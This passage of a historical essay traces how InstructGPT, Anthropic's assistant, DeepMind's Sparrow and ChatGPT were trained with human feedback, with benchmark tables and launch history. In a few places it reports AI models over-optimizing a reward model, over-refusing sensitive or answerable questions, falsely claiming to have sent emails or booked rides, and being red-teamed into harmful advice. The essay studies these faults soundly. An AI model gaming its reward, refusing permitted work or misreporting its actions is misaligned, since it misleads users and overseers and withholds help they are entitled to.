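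The likely reason is that academic datasets favor tasks a computer can grade, such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of what customers asked for. The researchers also suspected that the inputs in these datasets are less varied than real requests.

This test favored InstructGPT, since the test prompts came from the same source as most of its training prompts. It is also weak evidence for reinforcement learning in particular, because the supervised model, trained only on demonstrations, beat the FLAN model 70% of the time and the T0 model 73%. The comparison mainly shows the value of training on relevant prompts with good answers.

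### Gains from each stage

At all three model sizes, labelers liked the PPO models best, followed by the supervised models, GPT-3 with a prefix and plain GPT-3. Adding pretraining text made little difference to their preferences.

Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the supervised model of the same size 73% of the time, which measures what the later stages added. The gain from supervised fine-tuning has to be inferred. Labelers preferred the supervised model to the FLAN model 70% of the time, and they rated the FLAN model above plain GPT-3. The supervised model would therefore probably have beaten plain GPT-3 more than 70% of the time, so supervised fine-tuning likely contributed at least about as much as PPO.

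The table compares the stages at every size on an automatic test, TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions. It shows the percentage of answers that were both true and informative.

| Parameters | GPT-3 | Supervised | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 19.3 | 26.7 | 52.4 | 28.5 |
| 6 billion | 18.6 | 25.3 | 57.4 | 46.4 |
| 175 billion | 25.1 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |

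By this measure, supervised fine-tuning added between 2 and 7 points, while PPO without pretraining text added between 26 and 48 more. But Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the models used to grade these answers overstated the gains from PPO. When people did the grading, the improvement over GPT-3 was small but statistically significant, except for the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, which did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size.

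On other measures, supervised fine-tuning did most of the work. OpenAI's post combines results for all three sizes:

| Measure | GPT-3 | Supervised | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable for a customer assistant | 81% | 88% | 90% |
| Contains made-up content | 41% | 8% | 17% |

The post's figure for made-up content from InstructGPT is slightly lower than the paper's 21%, but both figures are at least twice the supervised model's. PPO therefore seems to have undone part of the improvement in accuracy. One possible reason is that the demonstrations were short, and short answers leave less room for invention. One published prompt asks for a shopping list based on a recipe. The labeler listed nine ingredients, while InstructGPT added quantities that weren't in the recipe, including eight zucchini and a pound of beef.

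Both stages took little compute compared with pretraining. The table gives compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion calculations per second for a day.

| Training run, 175 billion parameters | Petaflop/s-days | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 pretraining | 3,640 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| PPO with pretraining text | 60 | 1.6% |

Adding pretraining text doubled the training time, so it probably accounts for about half of the 60. These figures cover individual training runs and leave out failed experiments and labelers' pay. Ouyang and colleagues say the total cost, including data collection and experiments, was still a fraction of GPT-3's, but they don't say what fraction.

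OpenAI argued that so little training could teach the model little new, and that it mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. InstructGPT's behavior in other languages fits this view. More than 96% of the training data was in English. Yet when asked in French for a story about a time-traveling frog, InstructGPT wrote one in French, while GPT-3 responded with three more writing prompts. But when asked for the same story in Swedish, InstructGPT wrote it mostly in English. The researchers picked these prompts to illustrate the behavior and did not measure how often it occurred.

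### Repairing the alignment tax

PPO made the models worse at several academic tasks, a decline known as the alignment tax. The prompts for the following tests included worked examples. The tests use different scales, but a higher score is better on all of them.

| Test | GPT-3, 175B | Supervised, 175B | PPO, 175B | InstructGPT, 175B | InstructGPT, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 | 55.9 |
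| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 | 58.3 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 | 23.9 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 | 27.7 |

PPO lowered the SQuADv2 score by almost 18 points, and adding pretraining text brought it back to GPT-3's level. Translation scores recovered only partly. Adding pretraining text also helped less when the prompt contained no examples. In that setting, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, the PPO model 13.1 and InstructGPT 15.2.

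The researchers also tried a simpler fix, a stronger KL penalty, on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. They raised β to as much as 2, or 100 times its normal value, but the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered, and the reward dropped sharply. The scores probably didn't recover because the penalty applies only to the policy's answers to customers' prompts, so it does little to protect skills that those prompts don't use. Pretraining text covers a much wider range of subjects and styles than those prompts do.

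### Did a small model beat GPT-3?

The paper's best-known result is that labelers preferred outputs from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had its few-shot prefix. This preference does not show that the smaller model was as capable as the larger one.

In this test, "preferred" means that a labeler read a prompt and liked one answer better than another. Customers had written the test prompts for earlier InstructGPT models, so they were mostly plain instructions. Half were 49 tokens or shorter, and most customer prompts asked for some writing or a list of ideas. GPT-3 often failed to attempt these tasks. Labelers will prefer a small model's reasonable attempt to a large model's output that only adds more requests, even if the large model contains far more knowledge.

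The researchers saw that these prompts put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so they repeated the test with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The results were similar, so the type of prompt can't be the whole explanation. But other features of the test may have hidden differences in ability. The labelers hadn't written the prompts and couldn't see what the answers were for. They also had general instructions to skip prompts that required expertise they lacked, and a larger model's knowledge would probably have helped most on those prompts.

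On tests with known answers, however, the small InstructGPT did much worse than the large GPT-3, scoring at least 11 points lower on all four tests in the table above. It also did no better overall than the original GPT-3 of its own size, which scored 55.0 on HellaSwag, 58.9 on SQuADv2, 25.4 on DROP and 31.4 on translation. Fine-tuning made people like the small model's answers much more, but left its measured abilities about the same or slightly worse.

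The small model was also trained using a larger reward model, with 6 billion parameters. A developer working only with models of 1.3 billion parameters might not have got the same result.

Ouyang and colleagues argued that, for their customers' tasks, RLHF made models more helpful than a 100-fold increase in size did, at a much lower cost. The evidence supports this fairly narrow conclusion. The largest version of InstructGPT was the same size as GPT-3, but a news article by Kahn (2022), *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, described InstructGPT as a much smaller system, with about 1.5 billion parameters.

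### Remaining faults and the release

InstructGPT still made simple mistakes. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories instead of rejecting the premise. It also hedged too much, and didn't predict what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed. The researchers suspected it hedged because labelers had been told to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. It also had trouble with requests that set several conditions, such as ten films made in the 1930s and set in France.

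Following instructions better made the model easier to misuse. Labelers put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness during training, but put those two first in the final evaluations. In one published sample, InstructGPT gave advice on shoplifting. Its toxicity depended heavily on what the prompt asked for, as these automatic scores for the 175-billion-parameter models show.

| Instruction in the prompt | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
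|---|---|---|
| Be polite, respectful and unbiased | 0.233 | 0.196 |
| No instruction | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.285 | 0.400 |

OpenAI nevertheless judged InstructGPT good enough to become the default, but let customers keep using GPT-3. Jan Leike, who had worked on both Atari papers and now led OpenAI's alignment research, told Kahn that the beta customers and reviewers who had tried both models much preferred InstructGPT's answers. OpenAI also kept its other safeguards, including reviews of customers' applications before launch, content filters and monitoring for misuse.

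OpenAI said in a footnote that it had trained the models it released to customers on the same human feedback as the models in the paper, but with a "similar but slightly different" method, which it did not describe. The paper's measurements of PPO therefore apply to the research models and may not hold for the released ones.

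## Dialogue assistants at Anthropic and DeepMind, 2022

Anthropic and DeepMind also trained assistants with RLHF in 2022. Anthropic published its results in April, a month after OpenAI released the InstructGPT paper more widely, and DeepMind followed in September. Both laboratories collected human comparisons of responses during conversations, and neither had released its assistant to the public when ChatGPT came out.

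### A prompted assistant at Anthropic

In December 2021, at the end of Anthropic's first year, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) proposed building a general text assistant that was "helpful, honest, and harmless" in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They argued that researchers once had a good excuse for studying only narrow parts of this problem, because no capable general-purpose model existed, but that large language models had changed this.

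Anthropic's first assistant did not use reinforcement learning. Instead, researchers placed a prompt of about 4,600 words before each conversation. The prompt contained 14 invented exchanges between a person and a helpful assistant, which two of the researchers wrote without trying to optimize them. None of the exchanges showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, but the models often avoided harmful behavior anyway.

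They then trained a model to behave as if the prompt were always there, a technique they called context distillation. The new model learns to produce, without the prompt, the same next-token probabilities that the original model produces with it.

Askell and colleagues tested seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The prompt lowered the small models' scores on other tasks, presumably by interfering with how they processed those tasks, but barely changed the large models' scores.

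They also compared training models to imitate good answers with training them to rank answers. Models trained to rank were much better at picking out the better answer when quality varied by degree, as with summaries, but had little advantage when an answer was simply right or wrong, as with code that passes or fails its tests. This was a reason to collect comparisons for assistants, whose answers mostly vary by degree.

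### Conversation as the labeling task

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) added the reinforcement learning in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Labelers chatted with a model and asked for help with any task that could be done in text. At each turn the model offered two responses, the labeler picked one, and the conversation continued from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. The researchers chose this format because people find conversation familiar and almost any text task fits into it. They mostly let labelers decide what counted as helpful.

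Anthropic collected harmlessness data separately, through red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behavior from a model. Labelers might ask for help planning a bank robbery, for example, and then pick the more harmful of the model's two responses, which let them steer the conversation toward the most harmful behavior they could get.

| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
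|---|---|---|
| Model trained to act as if prompted | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best of several responses, usually 16, according to an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Policies trained with RLHF and replaced about once a week | 22,000 | 0 |

The training was simpler than InstructGPT's. Labelers wrote no example answers, and the policy started from the model trained to behave as if it had been given a prompt. PPO then trained the policy with a KL penalty so small that Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might be unnecessary. A language model generated 369,000 of the roughly 506,000 prompts. The reward models had up to 52 billion parameters, while InstructGPT's had 6 billion.

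Anthropic also observed over-optimization. The researchers split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained policies against only one of them. The two reward models gave the policy similar scores for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training scored the policy higher than the other did. Larger reward models were more robust. This test could understate the problem, because reward models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

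Labelers preferred the final assistant's responses over those of hired professional writers 56% of the time. Bai and colleagues warned against drawing strong conclusions from this result, because many of the writers' questions were easy and unrealistic.

### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. Reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance at predicting the harmlessness comparisons, and vice versa. This is because some requests are themselves harmful, so the most helpful response to someone planning a robbery, a good plan, is also a harmful one.

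A reward model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data has to distinguish the two kinds of request, and larger models did this better. When the researchers made harmlessness comparisons count ten times as much in training, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the smallest model but only 1.5% for the largest.

Early policies gave the same exaggerated answer to anything sensitive and recommended therapy if a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues blamed their data collection. Labelers had picked the worse response at each turn, so the data showed what to avoid but contained few examples of a thoughtful reply, such as explaining why a request is harmful or trying to talk the person out of it. A policy could score well on harmful requests just by refusing, which is easy to learn.

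Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved this. The researchers planned to have labelers pick the best response to harmful requests as well. Some of the conflict would probably remain, because labelers found the policy trained only for helpfulness more helpful but also far easier to provoke into harmful responses. In its next paper on the subject, *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic kept human comparisons for helpfulness but used AI feedback for harmlessness.

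### An alignment tax that depended on size

Bai and colleagues tested all seven model sizes before and after RLHF on exam questions (MMLU), science questions (ARC and OpenBookQA), trivia (TriviaQA), predicting the last word of a passage (Lambada) and choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag).

Without worked examples in the prompts, RLHF lowered the smaller models' average score and raised the average for the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. The two large models improved on every test except TriviaQA. With worked examples, they scored about the same as before RLHF. Bai and colleagues put the dividing line at about 10 billion parameters and called the gains an "alignment bonus".

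They found the same pattern in programming. They took models with extra training on Python code and applied RLHF using ordinary conversations, which contained almost no code. RLHF made small models worse and large ones better on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The gain was modest, and adding a few coding examples to the prompt helped slightly more than RLHF did.

Size may be only part of the explanation. Almost all the comparisons were of responses from 52-billion-parameter models, so a small policy's responses were unlike the text the reward models had been trained on. The multiple-choice tests also listed the possible answers in the prompt, which helps large models and hurts small ones, and this may make the change with size look more sudden than it was.

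The result also differs from OpenAI's, perhaps because the two groups used different tests and training steps. The scores of InstructGPT's 175-billion-parameter policy fell on several tests until the researchers added pretraining text to its training. The largest drops were on SQuADv2, DROP and translation, none of which were in Anthropic's main set of tests. Both sets included HellaSwag, but the OpenAI model's score on it had fallen during supervised fine-tuning, not during PPO. Anthropic skipped supervised fine-tuning on labelers' answers, so it may have avoided that drop.

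Bai and colleagues asked whether RLHF harms large models and answered with an "almost-categorical no". That is too strong as a general claim, but their warning that it can harm small models is well supported. A laboratory that had tried RLHF only on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters could easily have concluded that it makes models less capable.

### Sparrow and its rules

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, DeepMind's assistant for answering factual questions and follow-ups. DeepMind built Sparrow from Chinchilla, its 70-billion-parameter language model. Anthropic had let labelers interpret "harmful" for themselves, but DeepMind wrote 23 short rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice" and "Do not make statements which are threatening".

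Labelers read unfinished conversations and picked the best of several responses to each. In a second task, called adversarial probing, they received one rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and then judged whether it had. One reward model learned the labelers' preferences, and another learned to predict whether a response broke a given rule.

To test whether specific rules helped, the researchers collected 1,078 conversations with the assistant's starting point, Chinchilla with a prompt and no further training. In each one, a labeler tried to make the model break either one specific rule or a general ban on harmful statements. Other labelers, who judged all the conversations, agreed more often about whether the model had broken any specific rule than about whether it had been harmful in general (0.53 compared with 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A classifier that considered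 rules one at a time also performed better with half the data than a general one did with all of it. But the general ban was useful too, because at least 19 of 566 conversations that targeted it revealed harms that no specific rule covered.

Sparrow could also search Google and show labelers the passage it had used, much as WebGPT showed its quotes. For each reply, it wrote four responses without searching and four based on search results, then showed the user the one with the highest score:

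score = e^p / (e^p + e^a) × (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

Here p is the response's preference score, a is the average preference score, and each r is the predicted probability that the response follows one of the n rules. A single likely violation lowers the result only a little. With 23 rules, a response that scores 1 above average but has only a 10% chance of following one rule, and is certain to follow the rest, gets 0.73 × 0.90, or 0.66. An average response that is certain to follow every rule gets 0.50, so Sparrow would show the first one.

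DeepMind trained Sparrow with A2C, the reinforcement learning algorithm from the 2017 Atari experiments, instead of PPO. During training, Sparrow generated both sides of a conversation, sometimes starting from hostile questions that another copy of Chinchilla had generated.

### How often Sparrow broke rules and supported its answers

Labelers who tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule succeeded in 8% of conversations on average, but training brought no improvement on the rules against stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, medical advice and legal advice. To protect labelers' well-being, the researchers had collected less data on these rules, and Sparrow often found convincing web pages to support a response that broke them. Training on preferences alone made Sparrow more popular but also more likely to break rules, the same conflict that Anthropic had seen.

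When Sparrow gave evidence for a factual answer, labelers judged the answer plausible and supported by that evidence 78% of the time.

| System | Plausible and supported |
|---|---|
| Chinchilla with a prompt | 70% |
| Chinchilla with a prompt, best of 8 | 71% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, best of 8 | 76% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 8 (Sparrow) | 78% |

The last two figures each have a margin of error of two to three points, so this measure doesn't show that reinforcement learning improved on supervised fine-tuning. Supported answers can also be false. In a separate check of 100 ordinary conversations, the researchers rated about 80% of Sparrow's factual answers true or mostly true.

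### LaMDA, a chatbot without reinforcement learning

Google had described a larger chat system in January 2022. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) trained models with up to 137 billion parameters on public conversations and web pages. Labelers rated each response on its own instead of comparing responses, answering yes, no or maybe to questions such as whether it was sensible, specific, interesting or unsafe.

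LaMDA learned to predict these ratings. It wrote several candidate responses, discarded those it rated unsafe and chose the best of the rest. The researchers also used its ratings to pick 800,000 good turns out of 2.5 million in the pretraining conversations, then fine-tuned the model to imitate them. It learned to look things up by imitating labelers who used a search tool. Known sources supported 73.2% of its responses that made claims about the world. This figure isn't directly comparable to Sparrow's 78%, because the questions and judging differed.

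LaMDA shows that a laboratory could use human ratings to build a capable chatbot without reinforcement learning. Still, the ratings served a purpose similar to a reward model's, and Thoppilan and colleagues valued interesting responses more than Anthropic or OpenAI did.

### Why the assistants stayed unreleased

In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in spring 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Perrigo reports in *Inside Anthropic*, a profile for TIME magazine, that training ended in the summer, and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted to avoid setting off a race to build more powerful systems. According to NDTV, Amodei said on a podcast in February 2026 that Anthropic had feared an "arms race". He also called the decision not to release Claude "very commercially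 expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026).

These accounts all come from Anthropic after the event, and they make the company look responsible. Anthropic clearly had a working assistant, because Bai and colleagues had published sample conversations and human evaluations seven months before ChatGPT. But there is only the company's word for why it held Claude back, and for any suggestion that Claude was as good as ChatGPT.

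Before ChatGPT came out, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind had already given a reason not to release Sparrow, writing that its rules would "require substantial expansion and refinement before real-world usage". DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, later told the Swiss newspaper NZZ that Google and DeepMind were also working on such systems but hadn't released them for testing, and that he hadn't expected ChatGPT to spread so fast. In January 2023, The Independent reported that he was considering a private test of Sparrow that year. In March, Axios' *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky* (2023) reported that a wider release was still only planned.

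Google hadn't turned LaMDA into a product either. It said the main reason was safety concerns, though The Decoder suggested others could have contributed.

### Shared people and shared ideas

Three companies had assistants trained with RLHF within about nine months, and they differed in many of the details.

| | InstructGPT | Anthropic's assistant | Sparrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 175 billion parameters | 52 billion | 70 billion |
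| Starting point for reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning | Model trained to act as if prompted | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Algorithm | PPO | PPO | A2C |
| Labelers' task | Rank 4 to 9 answers | Choose between 2 responses in a chat | Choose the best response, and test rules |
| Web search | No | No | Yes |

The method therefore didn't depend on PPO or on one company's code, labelers or base model. Any laboratory with a large language model and money for labeling could probably have made it work by 2022.

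The three labs' projects shared people and ideas. OpenAI and DeepMind had published the 2017 Atari work together. Amodei and Geoffrey Irving had both worked on OpenAI's 2019 experiments with GPT-2. Amodei then co-founded Anthropic, while Irving went to DeepMind and helped supervise Sparrow. Anthropic's April 2022 paper had 31 authors, eight of whom had also worked on the GPT-3 paper. Amodei told Fortune (2023) that Anthropic's founders shared two beliefs, that models would keep improving with more computing power and that they would also need alignment work. Glaese and colleagues took their aims from Askell and colleagues, replacing "honest" with "correct", and modeled their cycle of labeling and training on OpenAI's.

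These links explain why the laboratories chose the same method, but they don't fully explain the timing. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had known how to train on comparisons since 2017, and a way to apply the method to language models had been public since 2019. Askell and colleagues said they started in 2021 because capable general-purpose models now existed, and Anthropic's poor results below 10 billion parameters support that explanation. OpenAI's success with summaries in 2020 may also have persuaded the others that the method was worth the expense. Either explanation would account for a cluster of assistants in 2022, so the dates alone can't distinguish between them.

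## From InstructGPT to ChatGPT, January to November 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, ten months after it announced that InstructGPT was the default in its API. In that time it fine-tuned a stronger base model, GPT-3.5, to hold conversations. It also finished training GPT-4, which made its staff much less interested in the chatbot they were about to release.

OpenAI published little about this work at the time. Its launch post describes how it trained ChatGPT, and a model index that it later took down describes the models it offered to developers. Most other details come from interviews that the people who built ChatGPT gave after it became famous. Schulman spoke to Patel in 2024. Nick Turley, who led the product work, spoke to the podcast host Rachitsky in 2025 (*Nick Turley*). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, spoke to Stratechery in 2026 (*An Interview with OpenAI President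 Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*). The three agree on the main events but are vague about dates.

| Date in 2022 | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| January 27 | InstructGPT becomes the default in the API | OpenAI's announcement |
| Early in the year | GPT-3.5 finishes training | OpenAI's launch post |
| March | Developers get text-davinci-002, a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | Public release |
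| Most of the year | Schulman's team builds a chat assistant on GPT-3.5 | Schulman's recollection |
| August | GPT-4 finishes training | Schulman's and Brockman's recollections |
| Around August | OpenAI decides to make a consumer product | Turley's recollection |
| About November 20 | Turley sets a ten-day deadline | Turley's recollection, counted back from the launch |
| Late November | Developers get text-davinci-003 | Public release |
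| November 30 | The public gets ChatGPT | OpenAI's launch post |

### GPT-3.5 and the text-davinci models

GPT-3.5 was a series of models, and developers used one of them for months before OpenAI made the name public. According to a Microsoft moderator's summary of OpenAI's index, the models were trained on a mixture of text and code written before the last quarter of 2021 (reply to Machida, 2023, *Is text-davinci-003 GPT 3.0 and different from ChatGPT, GPT-3.5?*). The series included code-davinci-002, a base model suited to completing code. OpenAI fine-tuned it into text-davinci-002, which followed instructions, and later released text-davinci-003 as an improvement. OpenAI hasn't said exactly which model in the series ChatGPT started from.

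The names suggest a steady sequence, but OpenAI changed the training method between the second and third versions.

| Model | Base | How OpenAI used human judgments | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | GPT-3 | Imitating demonstrations and top-rated outputs | No |
| text-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 | Imitating demonstrations and top-rated outputs | No |
| text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 | Reward model trained on comparisons | Yes |
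| ChatGPT | GPT-3.5 | Reward model trained on rankings of chat replies | Yes |

OpenAI trained the first two models with a method it called FeedME. Labelers scored the model's outputs from 1 to 7 for overall quality. OpenAI kept only the outputs that scored 7, added them to the answers labelers had written, and fine-tuned the model to imitate both. FeedME used human feedback but no reward model or reinforcement learning.

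FeedME is simple but wastes most of the labelers' work. If they score 1,000 outputs and give 150 of them a 7, the model trains on those 150 and learns nothing from the other 850. A reward model can learn from both good and bad outputs. But FeedME is less prone to over-optimization, because a person has approved every output the model imitates.

FeedME is probably the "slightly different" method that OpenAI mentioned in the footnote to its January announcement. If so, the customers who got InstructGPT by default in January were using a model trained without PPO. The first text-davinci model trained with PPO came out shortly before ChatGPT. So although OpenAI had PPO working on language models by 2019, models trained with it seem to have reached most customers at about the same time as the public.

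Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 doesn't isolate the effect of PPO, because OpenAI didn't say what else it had changed or whether text-davinci-003 had also gone through FeedME before PPO.

### The successor to WebGPT

Schulman's team started its chat assistant as a conversational version of WebGPT and built it on GPT-3.5. Google had already described chatbots such as LaMDA, but Schulman saw these as mostly for fun, because the examples in Google's papers had the model pretending to be a character. The OpenAI team wanted something more practical. They soon noticed that GPT-3.5 was good at helping with code, and this became one of the main things that excited them.

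At first, the assistant could browse the web. The team later gave browsing less emphasis because the model could already answer so much without it that browsing was no longer the most interesting part. The change simplified the product but removed the quotes that WebGPT's labelers had used to check answers. Without quotes, a labeler has to know whether an answer is true, look it up, or go by how convincing it sounds.

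Early versions also claimed abilities they didn't have. When asked to send an email or call an Uber, the assistant would claim to have done it. The team wrote a small number of examples in which the assistant explained that it couldn't do such things, and mixed them in with the other training data. Schulman recalled that there were about 30, and that they fixed the problem even for abilities they didn't mention, though he gave no measurements. He said such results excited him during development because people had thought of blatant hallucination as a basic flaw of language models, and fairly simple methods were reducing it.

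The team gave the assistant to friends and family and began to think about a public release. In 2023, Schulman told Manke, a writer at the University of California, Berkeley, that there were perhaps 30 or 40 testers. They liked the assistant, but "no one really raved about it."

### GPT-4 draws attention away

GPT-4 finished training in August. OpenAI's main reinforcement learning effort was still instruction following, since it sold instruction-following models, so the first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 used the InstructGPT methods and not the chat data. Schulman said these versions were sometimes amazing but also made a lot up and occasionally produced "pretty unhinged outputs." They weren't ready to release, though they were clearly much better than GPT-3.5.

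After that, Schulman told Patel, people at OpenAI forgot about chat "for a little while". Brockman described the same reaction to Stratechery, saying that whenever OpenAI has a new model, its staff see only the flaws in the previous one and can't imagine anyone wanting to use it. GPT-3.5 looked poor beside GPT-4, which could give a sensible answer to almost any question and got the top mark on a high-school biology exam.

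But GPT-4 also gave OpenAI reasons to release a chatbot. Brockman expected GPT-4 to be the product that changed the world, and he wanted OpenAI to test its servers on real users before its release. According to Turley, OpenAI decided around the time GPT-4 finished training to build something for consumers. So GPT-4 may have delayed work on the chat model and, a few months later, helped get it released. Neither Schulman nor Brockman said how long the chat project was neglected. If GPT-4 had taken longer to train, OpenAI might have released the chatbot earlier, or not at all.

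When the team returned to chat, they combined the instruction and chat data to try to get the advantages of both. According to Schulman, the chat models were easier to use and much better at recognizing their own limits.

### How OpenAI made the dialogue data

OpenAI's launch post describes how ChatGPT's training data differed from InstructGPT's. Labelers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, whereas an InstructGPT demonstration had been one prompt and one answer. Labelers could also see replies suggested by a model, which presumably saved time and may have kept their answers close to what the model could write.

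Second, OpenAI converted the InstructGPT dataset to the same format and mixed it in. OpenAI didn't describe the conversion, though the obvious way is to treat each prompt as a user's message and each answer as the assistant's reply. It also didn't say how large either part of the mixture was.

Third, OpenAI changed how it collected rankings. Labelers first chatted with the model. OpenAI then chose one of the model's messages at random, generated several alternatives to it, and had labelers rank them. The chosen message might be the model's fourth reply, written after the user asked it to correct the third. The reward model could then learn what makes a good follow-up as well as a good first answer. Anthropic had also collected comparisons during conversations, but its labelers' choices decided how the conversation continued.

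The rest followed the InstructGPT procedure, which OpenAI repeated several times.

OpenAI blamed some of ChatGPT's faults on this process. The model wrote too much and kept repeating that it was a language model trained by OpenAI. The company said this happened because labelers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough and because the policy had been over-optimized. On over-optimization, it cited the summarization work of Stiennon and colleagues and the scaling laws that Gao and colleagues had published the month before.

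ChatGPT also gave false answers that sounded plausible, and OpenAI listed three reasons why this was hard to fix:

- Reinforcement learning had no source of truth, so a convincing false answer could score well.
- Training the model to be more cautious made it refuse questions it could answer correctly.
- Imitation could mislead the model, because the best answer depends on what the model knows and not on what the labeler knows.

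The third reason is that a labeler can't tell which facts the model learned in pretraining. Suppose a labeler writes the correct birth year of a minor composer. If the model never learned that year from its pretraining text, imitating the answer trains it to guess. If the labeler instead writes "I don't know" and the model did learn the year, imitation trains it to withhold a correct answer.

The finished model also usually guessed what an ambiguous question meant instead of asking the user to clarify, although Schulman had chosen a conversational format partly because it allowed clarifying questions.

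### Why chat was a clearer task

Schulman also preferred chat because he thought the earlier models' task was poorly defined. In his words, the task was to "complete this text, but in a nice or helpful way", which he thought confused both the model and the people labeling its outputs.

Suppose the prompt is the first half of a complaint to an airline. A good output might finish the letter, correct its grammar, or reply on behalf of the airline, and labelers could reasonably disagree about which is best. In a chat, the user will usually have said what they want done with the text, and if they haven't, the assistant can ask.

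Less confusion among labelers would give the reward model a stronger signal. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if labelers prefer one output to another 60% of the time, the best-fitting gap between the outputs' scores is 0.4. If clearer expectations raise that rate to 90%, the gap is 2.2, so training rewards the policy much more for producing the better output.

Schulman said people already had "an intuitive sense of what a helpful robot should be like", so labelers needed less explanation. The InstructGPT data had mixed plain requests with prompts that contained worked examples, and the model had to figure out from each prompt what kind of text should follow. In the chat data, the model always played the same character, which Schulman thought gave it a more coherent personality and made it behave sensibly in more situations.

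Schulman's explanation is convincing, but it is one person's impression, and he gave no agreement rates for the two formats. It has some independent support, because Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had chosen conversation for a similar reason, that people find it familiar. Their choice also means that the format was known outside OpenAI in 2022.

### Ten days to build the product

Turley's account of how ChatGPT began differs from Schulman's and doesn't involve WebGPT. OpenAI's only text product was the API. Every change to a model could break customers' applications, so OpenAI couldn't experiment quickly. Users' feedback also reached OpenAI secondhand, through developers.

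OpenAI held a hackathon to find an idea for a consumer product. The volunteers included someone from the supercomputing team who had once built an iPhone app and a researcher who had written some server code. They used GPT-4 to build prototypes, including a bot that joined meetings and a tool for writing code. Whenever they tested one of these specialized products, people wanted to use it for something else. After a couple of months, the group decided to release something open-ended and see what people did with it. Turley told Rachitsky that he then set a ten-day deadline, which the group met.

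The two accounts fit together if Turley is describing the application and Schulman the model. Ten days was enough to build a web page for a model that Schulman's team had been training for months, but not to collect conversations, rank replies and run PPO several times. Rachitsky's description of ChatGPT as a hackathon project is fair only for the web page. In its launch post, OpenAI thanked more than 80 people, including Schulman and Jacob Hilton from the WebGPT project and Long Ouyang and Jan Leike from InstructGPT.

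The team kept that part small. In the OpenAI Podcast episode *Inside ChatGPT, AI assistants, and building at OpenAI* (2025), Turley and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, recalled arguments about what to include. The first version didn't save past conversations, although the team expected users to want that feature, and it was the first one users requested. Some people wondered whether two more weeks of training would produce a better model. The team planned to call the product "Chat with GPT-3.5" until about the night before the launch.

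### The decision to release

On the evening before ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's staff were still deciding whether to go ahead. Chen recalled that Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, asked the model ten hard questions and found perhaps five of the answers acceptable.

Other tests had been no more encouraging. Brockman remembered that OpenAI had to pay about 200 testers to use the assistant, when people should have been paying to use a promising product. These testers were probably a different group from Schulman's 30 or 40 friends and family. Brockman added that people close to the details could see some signs of demand that others could easily miss.

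The people who built ChatGPT have given several reasons for releasing it anyway. Brockman wanted practice at serving a language model to the public before GPT-4. Turley wanted to know what people would use it for, and planned to collect data over the holidays and then shut it down. In its launch post, OpenAI asked users to report bad answers and offered prizes of up to $500 in API credits for feedback. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven, in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, that the company thought of it as a "research preview". Liam Fedus, a scientist at the company, said they hadn't wanted to oversell it as a fundamental advance.

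These reasons are compatible, and in all of them ChatGPT was a step toward something else. People tend to exaggerate their surprise at a success, but there is other evidence that OpenAI expected little. Employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2023). Brockman announced that ChatGPT had reached a million users within five days.

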